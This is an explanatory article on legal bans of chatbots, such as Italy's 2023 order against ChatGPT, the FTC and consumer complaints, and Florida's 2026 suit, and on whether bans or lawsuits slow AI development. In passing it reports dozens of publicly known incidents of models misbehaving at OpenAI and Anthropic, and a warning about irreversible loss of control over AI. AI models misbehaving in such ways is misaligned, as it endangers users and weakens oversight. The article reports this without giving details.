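# Legal bans on chatbots and whether they slow AI development

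## What it means to ban a chatbot, and why some hope bans would slow AI

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Since early 2023, regulators, courts and governments in several countries have ordered companies to switch chatbots off, told internet providers to block them, or barred particular groups of people from using them. News reports tend to call all of these orders "bans", though they differ a good deal in what they stop and for whom. Italy's order against ChatGPT in March 2023, the first against that chatbot in a Western country, was based on privacy law. Later orders elsewhere were based on child protection or national security. Some campaigners hope that enough bans would make advanced AI a poor investment and so slow its development.

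### The service, the model and the next model

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the text goes to a data centre, where a model computes the reply. The model is a very large set of numbers that the developer has adjusted, over weeks or months of computing, until it predicts text well, a process called training. ChatGPT itself is a service, made up of the website and app, user accounts, filters and stored conversations. One model can be used in many services. In March 2023 OpenAI's models generated answers in both ChatGPT and Microsoft's search engine Bing, so closing ChatGPT would not by itself have closed Bing. Developers are also usually working on the next model while the public uses the current one.

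A legal order can target any of the three. A *service ban* is a legal order or block that stops people in a territory from using a chatbot, whether or not development of the underlying model continues. Most orders since 2023 have been service bans, and orders against models are rarer. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had just released, and Anthropic shut off access to both (Masnick, 2026, *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*). An authority may also issue a *model deletion order*, which makes a developer destroy or stop using a model because the developer built it from unlawfully obtained data. Florida's attorney general sought an order against training in September 2026, asking a court to block OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party,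 according to *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026).

The difference between service and model matters most when the developer has published the model's files. Anyone can download and run such an *open-weight model*, so closing the developer's own service does not remove the model.

The three targets are harder to separate in law than in engineering. Liguori and Foco (2023) report in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found among other things that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its algorithms. The objection was to training, but it led to users in Italy losing access to the service. Changing the service would not fully answer the objection, because developers had no good technique for removing one person's data from a trained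 model, as the risk-analysis firm RANE pointed out at the time. A privacy case that begins with a website can therefore threaten the model, at least in theory.

### The forms a ban takes

| Form | Who issues it | Who must act | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop processing personal data | A data protection authority | The company that runs the chatbot | The service, for people in the territory |
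| Geo-blocking | The company itself | The company | The service, for users who appear to be in the territory |
| Network block | A government, regulator or court | Internet providers | Connections to the service |
| Removal from app stores | A regulator or court, or the store's owner | Apple, Google and other store owners | New installations of the app |
| Ban on government devices | A government or agency, as employer | Its staff and IT departments | Use at work |
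| Ban for minors | A legislature, regulator, court or school authority | The company, or the school | Use by children |
| Court order against development | A court, when a plaintiff asks for it | The developer | Training or release of new models |

An order about personal data can shut down a chatbot in a country without explicitly banning it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets each national *data protection authority*, the public body that enforces the law, limit or forbid a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot cannot reply without processing what its users type, so a company that receives such an order has little choice but to block the country's users, as OpenAI did in Italy. In cross-border cases, the GDPR normally puts the authority of the country where the company has its main EU establishment in charge, a rule known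 as the *one-stop-shop*. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority can act against it in its own country.

*Geo-blocking* is a company's refusal to serve users who appear, usually from their internet address, to be in a given territory. Companies often do this to comply with an order, but they also do it unprompted. ITPro, in *Italy’s ChatGPT ban branded an “overreaction” by experts* (2023), listed Russia, Iran and North Korea as states that banned ChatGPT as part of wider internet censorship, whereas in China OpenAI itself withheld the service. The effect on users is much the same. They usually get around the block with a virtual private network, or VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. Businesses can't work around a block as easily. The Next Web (2023) reported a warning that companies with products built on ChatGPT's technology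 would "face uncertainty" in Italy and have to put other markets first.

In a *network block*, the authority orders internet providers to stop their customers from reaching the service. This does not require the company's cooperation, so it is the obvious tool against a developer that has no office in the country or ignores its regulators. Removal from app stores is milder. New users cannot install the app, but people who already have it can generally keep it, and the website stays open.

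Headlines about chatbot bans on government devices suggest broader bans than the ones imposed. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) is about a rule that has barred government employees since 26 October 2026 from using the browser versions of ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Everyone else in Sweden can still use both. The government acted as an employer with data to protect, and it did not need to find that either company had broken the law.

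Rules for minors range from outright exclusion to design requirements. New York City's public schools have banned certain generative AI for students. A California law restricts companion chatbots without banning them; Scribner notes that it requires them to follow a protocol when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and to alert parents when a child disables safety settings. Rules about conduct can still have the effect of a ban if companies find it easier to withdraw a service than to comply. A Chinese rule that took effect on 15 July 2026 forbids AI services from manipulating users' feelings to lead them into poor decisions and from encouraging unhealthy habits in minors, and it no longer allows "replacing social interaction" as a service's goal. Stanciuc (2026) describes in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* how ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent responded by withdrawing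 their AI-companion apps for adults as well as minors.

Of the forms of ban in the table, only a court order against development directly restricts training. In the Florida case, the attorney general is asking for a *temporary injunction*, a court order that makes a party do or stop something before the court has decided the case. Besides the limits on new models, he wants minors kept off ChatGPT and its human-like features limited while the lawsuit proceeds. Scribner suggests that if OpenAI lost, it might change the product nationwide, tailor a version for Florida or stop offering some services there.

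Bans also differ in how long they are meant to last. A *suspension* is a service ban that the authority intends to be temporary, usually while an investigation or lawsuit proceeds. A *conditional ban* is one that the authority will lift once the company meets stated conditions. Italy's order began as a suspension and became conditional within two weeks, when the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali promised in its statement *ChatGPT* (2023) to lift the restriction if OpenAI met a set of demands, most of them due by 30 April.

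### The last days of March 2023

Three attempts to restrain OpenAI came within about three days of each other, each with a different target. On 29 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks to humanity's survival, released *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than a thousand signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly, but its proposal allowed existing chatbots to stay online.

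The next day, 30 March, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group in Washington, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency. CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) asked the agency to investigate OpenAI and forbid further commercial releases of GPT-4. The European Consumer Organisation also called for investigations that day, and the Garante issued its order on the personal data of people in Italy. The order became public on the 31st.

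There is little evidence that this sequence was a coordinated campaign. CAIDP mentioned the open letter in its complaint, but it had announced its plan ten days earlier, as Meyer (2023) noted in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*. ISACA's *AI Systems Training Pause Sought* found no cause-and-effect link between the letter and the Italian order. Of the three documents, only the Italian order was binding, and it bound OpenAI as soon as the company received it. Nobody had to obey the letter, and the Federal Trade Commission was free to set the complaint aside.

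By 3 April, regulators in other European countries were studying whether they needed harsher measures against chatbots and whether to coordinate them, according to Reuters' *Italy's ChatGPT ban attracts EU privacy regulators* (2023).

### The slowing argument

*Legal assistance for victims of AI* suggests that legal trouble could slow AI. The short post, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by evidence and calculation, proposes a charity that would help people harmed by chatbots to sue. It argues that, besides helping the victims, the lawsuits would scare off investors and new entrants, damage the companies' reputations and make large organisations more cautious, all of which would "make AI a worse investment". *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*, a funding proposal on the site Manifund, says the delay would give researchers time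 to develop methods of controlling advanced AI, or to find out that control is impossible.

Both texts are about lawsuits. The reasoning carries over to bans easily enough, since a ban takes away customers as well as adding legal risk. Set out as a chain, it has four links:

1. Bans cut a company's revenue or raise its legal risk.
2. Investors and the company then expect less profit from new models.
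3. They spend less on building them.
4. Progress slows at the frontier, that is, among *frontier models*, the most capable at a given time, which are costly to train and which only a few companies build.

The best argument that bans would slow AI is that even one small ban changes what people expect of future bans. This argument does not depend on lost subscriptions in any one country. In 2023 a GDPR investigation could end in a fine of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and RANE expected that any order to change how ChatGPT was built would set a precedent for the whole EU. Business customers might also hesitate to build on a product that a regulator could suddenly block.

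RANE, however, forecast that bans and calls for a pause would slow the growth of AI somewhat without stopping it, because better hardware kept making larger models feasible and developers would go on building them for as long as investors stayed interested. Only a wholesale ban on tools such as ChatGPT, which RANE thought unlikely, would put investors off. A reply to the forum post argues that punishing companies for what they do in public could make AI research more secretive and teach large corporations to defend themselves better. Scaring away new entrants, which the post describes as a benefit, could also leave more of the market to the few companies that train frontier models.

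A restriction can also cause *displacement*, the movement of users, revenue or development to another company, country or form of use. If Italians who lose ChatGPT switch to a rival chatbot, OpenAI loses revenue but the industry as a whole does not. OpenAI itself may lose little if they keep using ChatGPT through a VPN.

Researchers can test the first link fairly directly by comparing users, firms and legal costs before and after a ban with known start and end dates. For the second, they can look at share prices, funding rounds and what companies tell their investors. The third is harder to test because they can see how much is spent on AI, but not how much more would have been spent without a ban. The fourth is the hardest because nobody can observe how fast the frontier would have moved otherwise, and a slowdown can have other causes. For example, Walker and Lotz (2026) reported in *Florida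 asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that by late September 2026 OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Florida had sued the company in June, but the pause also followed dozens of publicly known incidents of models misbehaving at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the timing alone cannot show that the lawsuit contributed.

An effective order against training would not depend on the first three links. It would stop the work directly, whatever investors thought, so its success would be weak evidence about whether service bans can do the same by reducing investment.

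### The reasons authorities give

Authorities that have imposed bans have seldom said they were trying to slow AI. The Garante cited privacy, inaccurate personal information and the lack of any age check. Sweden's government was worried about where its data went, and Chinese regulators cited concerns about mental health and minors. In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that uses of AI that put children at risk must be banned, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Macron wants AI ban wherever it threatens children* (2026).

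Florida is a partial exception. In June 2026, the state sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceiving consumers and endangering children. The state's September motion goes much further. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the motion's description of OpenAI as "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" and a warning from Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, about an irreversible loss of control over AI.

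The stated reason for a ban matters because it usually determines what ends the ban. If an authority bans a chatbot for lacking an age check, that complaint no longer applies once the company adds one, which it can do without training a smaller model or delaying training.

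## Campaigns and joint complaints that seek bans

A campaign group that wants a chatbot taken offline must either complain to an authority with the power to do this or help somebody with a legal claim to sue. Either way, it has to argue from an existing law, and the law it chooses limits what it can win. For instance, a privacy complaint can lead to an order about personal data but is unlikely to lead to a cap on model size.

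Under the GDPR, people who think a company has mishandled their data may complain to a data protection authority, which must look into the matter. They can go to court if they hear nothing from it for three months. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes complaints about companies from anyone, but it does not have to investigate or reply.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

The complaint that CAIDP filed against OpenAI on 30 March 2023 relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives consumers if it makes claims about a product without a reasonable basis. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

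CAIDP took much of its evidence from OpenAI. In the documents it published with GPT-4 two weeks earlier, the company had acknowledged that the model could reproduce demeaning stereotypes and had named disinformation, weapons and cyberattacks as dangers. CAIDP argued that OpenAI had released the model fully aware of these risks and without any independent assessment, and that a disclaimer in its usage policy could not relieve it of responsibility.

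CAIDP's other argument was weaker. It cited two sets of international AI principles and said both were "established public policies", which the FTC may consider when it decides whether a practice is unfair. But the statute, quoted in a footnote to the complaint, bars the FTC from using such policies as the primary basis for its decision. CAIDP therefore still had to show injury to consumers, and much of the injury it described was potential.

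CAIDP's complaint asked the FTC to halt "further commercial deployment of GPT" and to require an independent assessment before OpenAI deployed any more models. It also sought assessments throughout a product's life, a public system for reporting incidents, and rules for the whole generative AI industry. CAIDP (2023) reproduces a letter in which its leaders, Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, described the aim as a moratorium on new commercial versions, so that institutions and laws could catch up. They added that they favoured growth and innovation. Under such an order, OpenAI could have kept training models but not sold new ones in its home market, which could have cost it far more than losing users in one foreign country.

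CAIDP complained publicly that the FTC had not acknowledged its filing, and on 10 July it sent a supplement with new evidence. Three days later the *Washington Post* revealed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. The agency had sent the company a 20-page letter demanding details of its technology, customers, privacy safeguards and data security, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* (Hamilton, 2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to the leak but promised to cooperate.

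CAIDP described this as the investigation it had requested and found that the FTC's questions closely followed its complaint. The complaint may well have had some influence, but the FTC declined to comment, and it was already interested in chatbots before the complaint. The agency had published a warning about deceptive chatbots on 20 March, which CAIDP itself had quoted.

In November 2023 CAIDP filed another 37 pages, urging the FTC to complete its work and issue an order. The FTC did not halt GPT, and OpenAI continued to release new models. In 2024 a second Washington group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), filed *In re OpenAI*, in which it asked the FTC for an investigation, an injunction and deletion, a remedy that CAIDP had not listed.

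By then this approach was becoming less viable. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review every investigation begun under the previous administration to ensure that none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation", as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports. It also told the agency to reconsider its past orders. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which offers an AI writing tool. The FTC's head of consumer protection, Christopher Mufarrige, said that the law did not allow the agency to condemn a technology merely because someone might misuse it. A complaint based largely on potential harms, like CAIDP's, would be hard to win under that standard.

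The FTC has still investigated chatbot companies. In September 2025 it demanded information about children's safety from several of them, including OpenAI, Meta and Google. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) called the inquiry a rare rebuke from the Trump administration. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a new consumer-protection probe, which reportedly covers safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In the three and a half years after CAIDP's complaint, the FTC demanded information from OpenAI at least three times but did not order a halt.

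American states can also act jointly. A coalition of 42 states sent a warning letter to chatbot companies in December 2025 and subpoenaed OpenAI the following June, about a week after the company filed for a stock market listing, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. A subpoena requires a company to hand over records, but the states would need a court order or a settlement to stop a service.

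### The European consumer appeal

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) is an umbrella group for 46 consumer organisations in 32 countries. Its appeal, made on the same day as CAIDP's complaint, was connected to it. BEUC's *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023) cited the American filing in its opening sentence, and Meyer described the two as a coordinated pushback. BEUC asked EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots but, unlike CAIDP, did not request a halt. It was worried about the regulatory gap before the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which was still under negotiation and would take years to apply.

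In April BEUC wrote to two European networks of authorities, one for product safety and one for consumer protection, according to Reuters' *Consumer protection bodies urged to investigate ChatGPT, others* (2023). In June, consumer groups from 14 countries urged their national authorities to investigate generative AI and enforce existing law. They timed this to coincide with a report on the technology by Norway's consumer council, according to BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023). This was the broadest joint action by campaigners in ChatGPT's first months, and it also did not ask for a ban.

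It is hard to find an order that resulted from BEUC's appeals. Niko Härting, a technology lawyer in Berlin, told Meyer that there was "no chance" of EU-level regulators taking action while the AI Act was under negotiation. National authorities could act, but Italy's Garante issued its order on the same day as BEUC's first appeal, too soon for the appeal to have caused it. Hungary's competition authority, the GVH, later opened a case about what Microsoft told consumers about its AI search service, but it is unclear whether BEUC's letters had anything to do with that.

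### The complaints against Chai

Also in 2023, a group in Belgium filed two complaints against Chai Research, whose app Chai offers companion chatbots, which act as friends, romantic partners or even therapists. One complaint went to the Belgian data protection authority and the other to the economy ministry's contact point for consumer protection. Dewitte explains in *The risks of AI companion chatbots* that the complainants chose Chai because it relied on independent developers and rewarded them for keeping users engaged, which in effect left part of the safety work to people with little reason to do it.

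They mainly argued that Chai had no process for finding and reducing the risks to its users. They also objected to the lack of a proper age check, the unclear information about data, and the advertising that funded the app. They wanted a decision close to a conditional ban, which would make the availability of companion chatbots depend on a thorough risk assessment beforehand.

Early in 2023 Italy's Garante had imposed bans on Replika, another companion app, and then on ChatGPT. Dewitte thought neither order changed how the products fundamentally worked. He called the new age checks "window dressing" and argued that nothing OpenAI did for existing users could supply a legal basis for data it had already collected for training. Replika's owner suspended erotic role-play after the Italian order, then brought it back as a feature for paying subscribers. Dewitte advocates stricter enforcement,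 so he had no reason to play down what the bans achieved. If he is right, a ban can achieve its stated aims without changing the company's business much.

The complainants published the full text of their filings and their evidence so that people in other countries could copy them. They also hoped that a national authority would take the matter to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Article 64(2) of the GDPR allows an authority to ask the Board for an opinion on a question that affects more than one member state. An opinion can lead the authorities to take the same position, but it does not order a company to do anything.

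### Lawsuits intended to slow AI

CAIDP and the consumer groups wanted safer products and time for the law to catch up, but a few people in the effective altruism movement have proposed legal action openly intended to slow AI development. The forum post on legal assistance for victims of AI proposed a charity modelled on the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American group that supports landmark cases on internet freedom. The post's author thought the EU especially promising because the European Commission had proposed a directive, since withdrawn, that would have made it easier to sue over AI products. The author was unsure that the charity would make a big difference, but thought it at least as likely to help as academic research on AI safety.

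One reader suggested that chatbots might break thousands of existing rules. A chatbot that discusses symptoms could violate medical privacy law, and one that gives legal or medical advice might be practising without a licence. The reader added that professional associations have money, experience of such lawsuits and jobs to protect. A lawyer who replied was more doubtful. The main American medical privacy law applies only to certain kinds of organisation, and a general-purpose chatbot probably isn't covered. A foreign judgment is of little use unless the company has assets in that country or a court elsewhere agrees to enforce it, and companies can avoid places with unfriendly laws. The lawyer also expected most services to come from other businesses that license a model. Those businesses would be the natural defendants, and courts do not generally hold toolmakers responsible for what customers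 do with their tools. If so, many lawsuits would not be against the companies that build frontier models.

Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner for restrictions on AI, put forward a more detailed plan in September 2023. He wanted funders worried about human extinction to pay for lawsuits by artists and writers whose work AI companies had copied for training. Six such class actions were already under way in the United States. Ellen thought the case was stronger in the EU, where nobody had yet sued, because European law protects rights holders against commercial copying that harms the normal use of their work. He hoped the project would become a template for later suits, which could use employment law on behalf of underpaid data workers, product safety law against harmful uses, and environmental law against data centres.

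Ellen preferred courts to new legislation partly because a new law might take a year or two to pass and longer to enforce. He also believed that AI companies would weaken any new rules by lobbying, whereas in a lawsuit they could only try not to lose. His model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find. He credited these suits with preventing an expansion of coal power during Donald Trump's first presidency.

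The comparison with coal partly holds, because delay is expensive for any project that needs a lot of money up front, and a plaintiff need not share the funder's larger goal. But a coal plant is tied to its site and permits, so a lawsuit that blocks the plant also blocks the electricity it would have produced, whereas an AI developer that loses one source of training data may find or license another. Coal was also losing customers to cheap gas while the Sierra Club was suing, and AI companies have had no comparable trouble attracting money.

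Parts of these proposals now exist. The Tech Justice Law Project, an American non-profit similar to the charity described in the forum post, listed active cases in 2026 against OpenAI, Meta and the companion-chatbot company Character Technologies. But the state of Florida made the most direct attempt to slow AI development through a court.

### The case against such lawsuits

Ellen's plan drew several objections from people who shared his fear of advanced AI, and he accepted some of them. One critic warned that losing a case can set a precedent that makes the next one harder to win, and thought this had happened with the FTC's antitrust lawsuits under Lina Khan. Ellen agreed. He noted that the artists' complaint over the image generator Stable Diffusion contained technical mistakes, and he wanted to prepare a European case more carefully. Courts in most EU countries are not formally bound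 by earlier rulings, though judges do consider them.

The argument about people inside the AI companies was more heated. A critic feared that "nuisance lawsuits" would convince sympathetic employees that the safety movement was acting in bad faith, and thought the suits would probably never be more than a minor nuisance to the companies. Ellen replied that years of friendly relations had only helped the companies grow, and that the companies had no reason to slow down for people who would never confront them. The critic conceded that the movement had relied too much on persuasion from inside and now also needed outside pressure, but the two still disagreed about whether lawsuits were the right kind.

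Timing is a more serious problem for anyone who expects AI to become dangerous suddenly. Courts mostly award remedies for harm that has already happened, but a model might become dangerous during development, before the public has used it or anyone has a claim. Ellen accepted that the objection made sense for people who believe in that scenario, though he did not believe in it himself. Another reader doubted that any case would end within six to twelve months, appeals included, and thought the money would do more good in a campaign for a worldwide moratorium. Ellen countered that treaties take even longer, citing the one against the spread of nuclear weapons, which took from 1946 to 1968 to negotiate. He also argued that many lawsuits can run in parallel and that each needs only a few people to agree.

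The plan's critics also thought the harm in the lawsuit was different from the harm they feared. A company that pays royalties may satisfy artists and still build more capable models, and an AI that runs on geothermal power is no less dangerous than one that runs on coal. Ellen agreed about energy, but he answered that money alone would not satisfy many artists, who wanted a right to refuse and would be happy if no large models were trained on their work at all.

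A supporter of the plan compared it to helping with a lawsuit against a coal plant. People nearby object to the plant because it will spoil their view, and they sue on the grounds that the builder skipped some planning steps. An environmental group cares about carbon emissions rather than the view, but the supporter argued that it would be foolish not to help, since the lawsuit delays the builder, costs it money and might end the project. This argument is a good reason to support a lawsuit that could stop or seriously delay a model, but it gives little reason to support one that the company can settle with a payment or a change to its app, because the model would still go ahead.

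### How regulators coordinate

Within days of Italy's order, Spain's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board to take up ChatGPT because of its possible effects on privacy, Gizmodo reported. On 13 April 2023 the Board created a task force to "foster cooperation" and exchange information about possible enforcement. A source at one national authority told Reuters that the members hoped to align their policies but that this would take time.

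The national regulators needed a task force because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU until February 2024, so the one-stop-shop did not apply and each regulator could reach its own result. The task force brought the regulators together but could not give orders to them or to OpenAI. The Board itself can issue binding decisions when authorities disagree about certain cross-border cases, or when one of them asks for an urgent ruling. Such a decision is addressed to the authorities, which must then act against the company. However, most of these disagreements concern a lead authority's draft decision, and ChatGPT had no lead authority in 2023.

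The task force published its findings in May 2024, thirteen months after it was set up. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* set out the authorities' common views on questions such as the collection of training data from the web. The authorities judged that OpenAI's efforts to reduce false output were not enough to meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement, according to Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024). This was a serious criticism, since no developer knew how to make a chatbot reliably accurate. But ChatGPT stayed online. The task force's views were preliminary and did not bind any authority in its own investigation, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024).

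Much the same sequence followed in 2025 with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. Italy issued an order against the companies behind it on 30 January, and the other authorities discussed it at a Board meeting on 11 February. According to the minutes, EDPB's *102nd Plenary meeting* (2025), some authorities were already looking into the matter, and noyb, an Austrian privacy group, had filed several complaints about transfers of personal data to China. The members widened the ChatGPT task force to cover enforcement of privacy law against AI in general. They also decided to set up a quick response team for urgent cases, without limiting any authority's power to act alone.

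Campaigners therefore have several ways to seek a ban. A complaint has to persuade only one national authority, and an order from that authority will bring the matter before all the others. But the members of the Board have shown no wish to slow AI. At the February meeting, one authority stressed that developing AI is in principle compatible with the GDPR, and the Board's chair, Anu Talus, said in the EDPB's announcement that the law is a framework that promotes responsible innovation.

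Data protection authorities in Latin America, Spain and Portugal have a looser forum, the Ibero-American Data Protection Network (RIPD). In 2023 its 16 participating authorities agreed to begin supervising ChatGPT together, the network's first coordinated effort of this kind, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *RIPD launches coordinated action against ChatGPT*. They were concerned about OpenAI's legal grounds for using personal data, transfers to third parties without consent, and security. The network has no equivalent of the GDPR and cannot issue binding decisions, so any order against OpenAI would have had to come from an individual member under its own country's law.

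## Data protection orders and the Italian ban on ChatGPT

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation into ChatGPT on its own initiative after newspapers reported a data leak. Ten days after the leak, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT went offline there but returned within a month. The legal dispute lasted three more years, until a court ended it, at least for now, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

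### The powers in the GDPR

The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people inside, even free of charge. OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview, and that the law applied only once Europeans had discovered it and begun using it as a service. The Garante rejected this argument in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which fined the company and dated its obligations from 30 November 2022, the day it released ChatGPT worldwide.

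A company covered by the GDPR needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. The law lists six, and three come up in disputes about chatbots: the person's consent, a contract with the person, and *legitimate interest*, meaning the company has a good reason of its own that the person's rights do not outweigh. The company must also tell people how it uses their data, keep the data accurate, and build protections into the product from the start. Liguori and Foco list the articles that the Garante thought OpenAI had breached: 5 (general principles, including accuracy), 6 (legal basis), 8 (children's consent), 13 (information) and 25 (protection by design).

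Article 58 gives an authority several powers, and Italy used three of them against OpenAI. Article 58(2)(f) lets an authority limit or ban processing, temporarily or permanently. Article 58(2)(d) lets it order a company to bring its processing into line with the law in a particular way and by a particular date. It can also impose a fine. Defying an order is itself a breach, punishable by a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. An authority can impose a temporary limit before it finishes investigating, so it can act much faster under Article 58(2)(f) than by imposing a fine.

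An order under Article 58(2)(f) is enough to shut down a chatbot, because a chatbot can't reply without processing what its users type. The company can't remove the personal data beforehand because it doesn't know what users will type.

Under the Garante's own urgency procedure, its president can act alone when there is no time to convene the other members, but the measure lapses unless they ratify it at a meeting within thirty days. The president issued the ChatGPT order this way on 30 March, and the other members ratified it on 8 April.

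Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop system, a national authority normally has to leave a cross-border case to the lead authority. Article 66 lets it act first in exceptional circumstances, if people's rights need urgent protection. The measure applies only in the authority's own country and for at most three months. For a longer-lasting measure, the authority must ask the European Data Protection Board for an urgent opinion or decision. The Garante did not need Article 66 in March 2023, because OpenAI had no lead authority yet. It would need Article 66 to issue a similar order against OpenAI today.

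### From the leak to the block

On 20 March 2023 a bug mixed up the queues through which ChatGPT returns answers to users. For nine hours some people could see the titles of strangers' conversations and the names, email addresses and partial card details of some subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. The fault affected 1.2% of the subscribers active in those hours, up to 440 of them in Italy, according to the Garante. OpenAI fixed it the same day.

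The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a leak. OpenAI reported its leak to the Irish Data Protection Commission on 23 March, the day before it incorporated a subsidiary in Ireland, and assumed that the Commission would tell the other authorities. The Garante, which had learned of the leak from the press, later held that a company with no establishment in the EU had to notify each authority whose residents the leak had affected.

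Besides the leak, the order of 30 March covered the lack of a legal basis for training, the false information about people, OpenAI's failure to tell people that it was collecting their data, and the lack of an age check in a service whose terms required users to be at least 13. The Italian news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) that the order stopped ChatGPT until it complied with privacy law. OpenAI had 20 days to tell the Garante what it had done to comply.

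OpenAI did not contest the order and blocked its Italian users, who numbered about 1.8 million a month by the Garante's count. But the order covered everybody in Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT but whose details had reached the model from the web. The block did not protect them, since a user in France could still ask ChatGPT about them.

Negotiations began almost at once. OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, and its executives spoke to the Garante by video on 5 April. In letters on 6 and 7 April, the company promised to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the ban.

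### The nine conditions

The Garante replied with nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would lift the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven.

| Condition | Deadline (2023) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain publicly how it uses personal data in training | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and help pages that cover training |
| 2. Let people who don't use ChatGPT object to the use of their data | 30 April | Put an objection form online |
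| 3. Correct false personal data on request, or erase it where correction is impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form or email, and said it was still researching correction |
| 4. Show the privacy notice before sign-up | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and sign-up pages |
| 5. Stop citing a contract as the basis for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
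| 6. Let users keep their conversations out of training | 30 April | Provided an opt-out form |
| 7. Ask users' age and turn away minors | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users to confirm their age |
| 8. Submit a plan for real age verification | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper advertisements and an interview without agreeing the content |

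On 28 April OpenAI told the Garante that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT came back the same day, 29 days after the order.

The Garante did not enforce every condition exactly as written. Condition 7 called for an age gate that would exclude minors, but OpenAI's gate blocked only users who gave an age under 13, and let in those aged 13 to 17 if they said a parent had agreed. The Garante still counted the gate in OpenAI's favour when it set the fine. Stronger checks through the verification service Yoti followed in the autumn, for users in Italy only. Yoti could estimate a user's age from a selfie, read it from an identity document, or rely on a credit card.

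OpenAI went beyond condition 2, in which the Garante had asked for an objection tool for people connecting from Italy, by offering one to users across Europe. Some of the changes had begun before the ban. OpenAI had published an online opt-out form for users' conversations in February 2023, and on 14 March it had revised its privacy policy to mention its legitimate interests. At a hearing in April 2024, the company acknowledged that people who did not use ChatGPT could not opt out until the Garante intervened.

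For the information campaign, OpenAI arranged an interview with Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, in *La Repubblica*, and bought space in that paper and *La Stampa*. The Garante objected strongly because it had not approved any of this in advance. OpenAI then offered television and newspaper plans, but the Garante thought they would reach too few people. OpenAI called the affair a misunderstanding and said it had no marketing department at the time.

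### What OpenAI did not have to change

None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to delete or retrain a model, or to delay the next one. When ChatGPT became available in Italy again, it ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same models, trained on the same personal data, as before the ban.

The most important concession was in condition 5, which allowed OpenAI to rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. Consent would have required OpenAI to get each user's permission before training on their conversations, whereas legitimate interest allows a company to train unless the person objects. The condition also covered only users' data, although the Garante's original objection was largely about what OpenAI had collected from the web. People who had never used ChatGPT got a right to object, which few of them were likely to exercise.

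OpenAI later told the Garante that more than 99% of the data in the first and largest stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The company said it could not exclude all personal information in advance, because a model needs some of it to learn how language works and to answer questions. A strict ruling on the legal basis for using personal data would therefore have threatened the way OpenAI builds its models, but the Garante did not make one.

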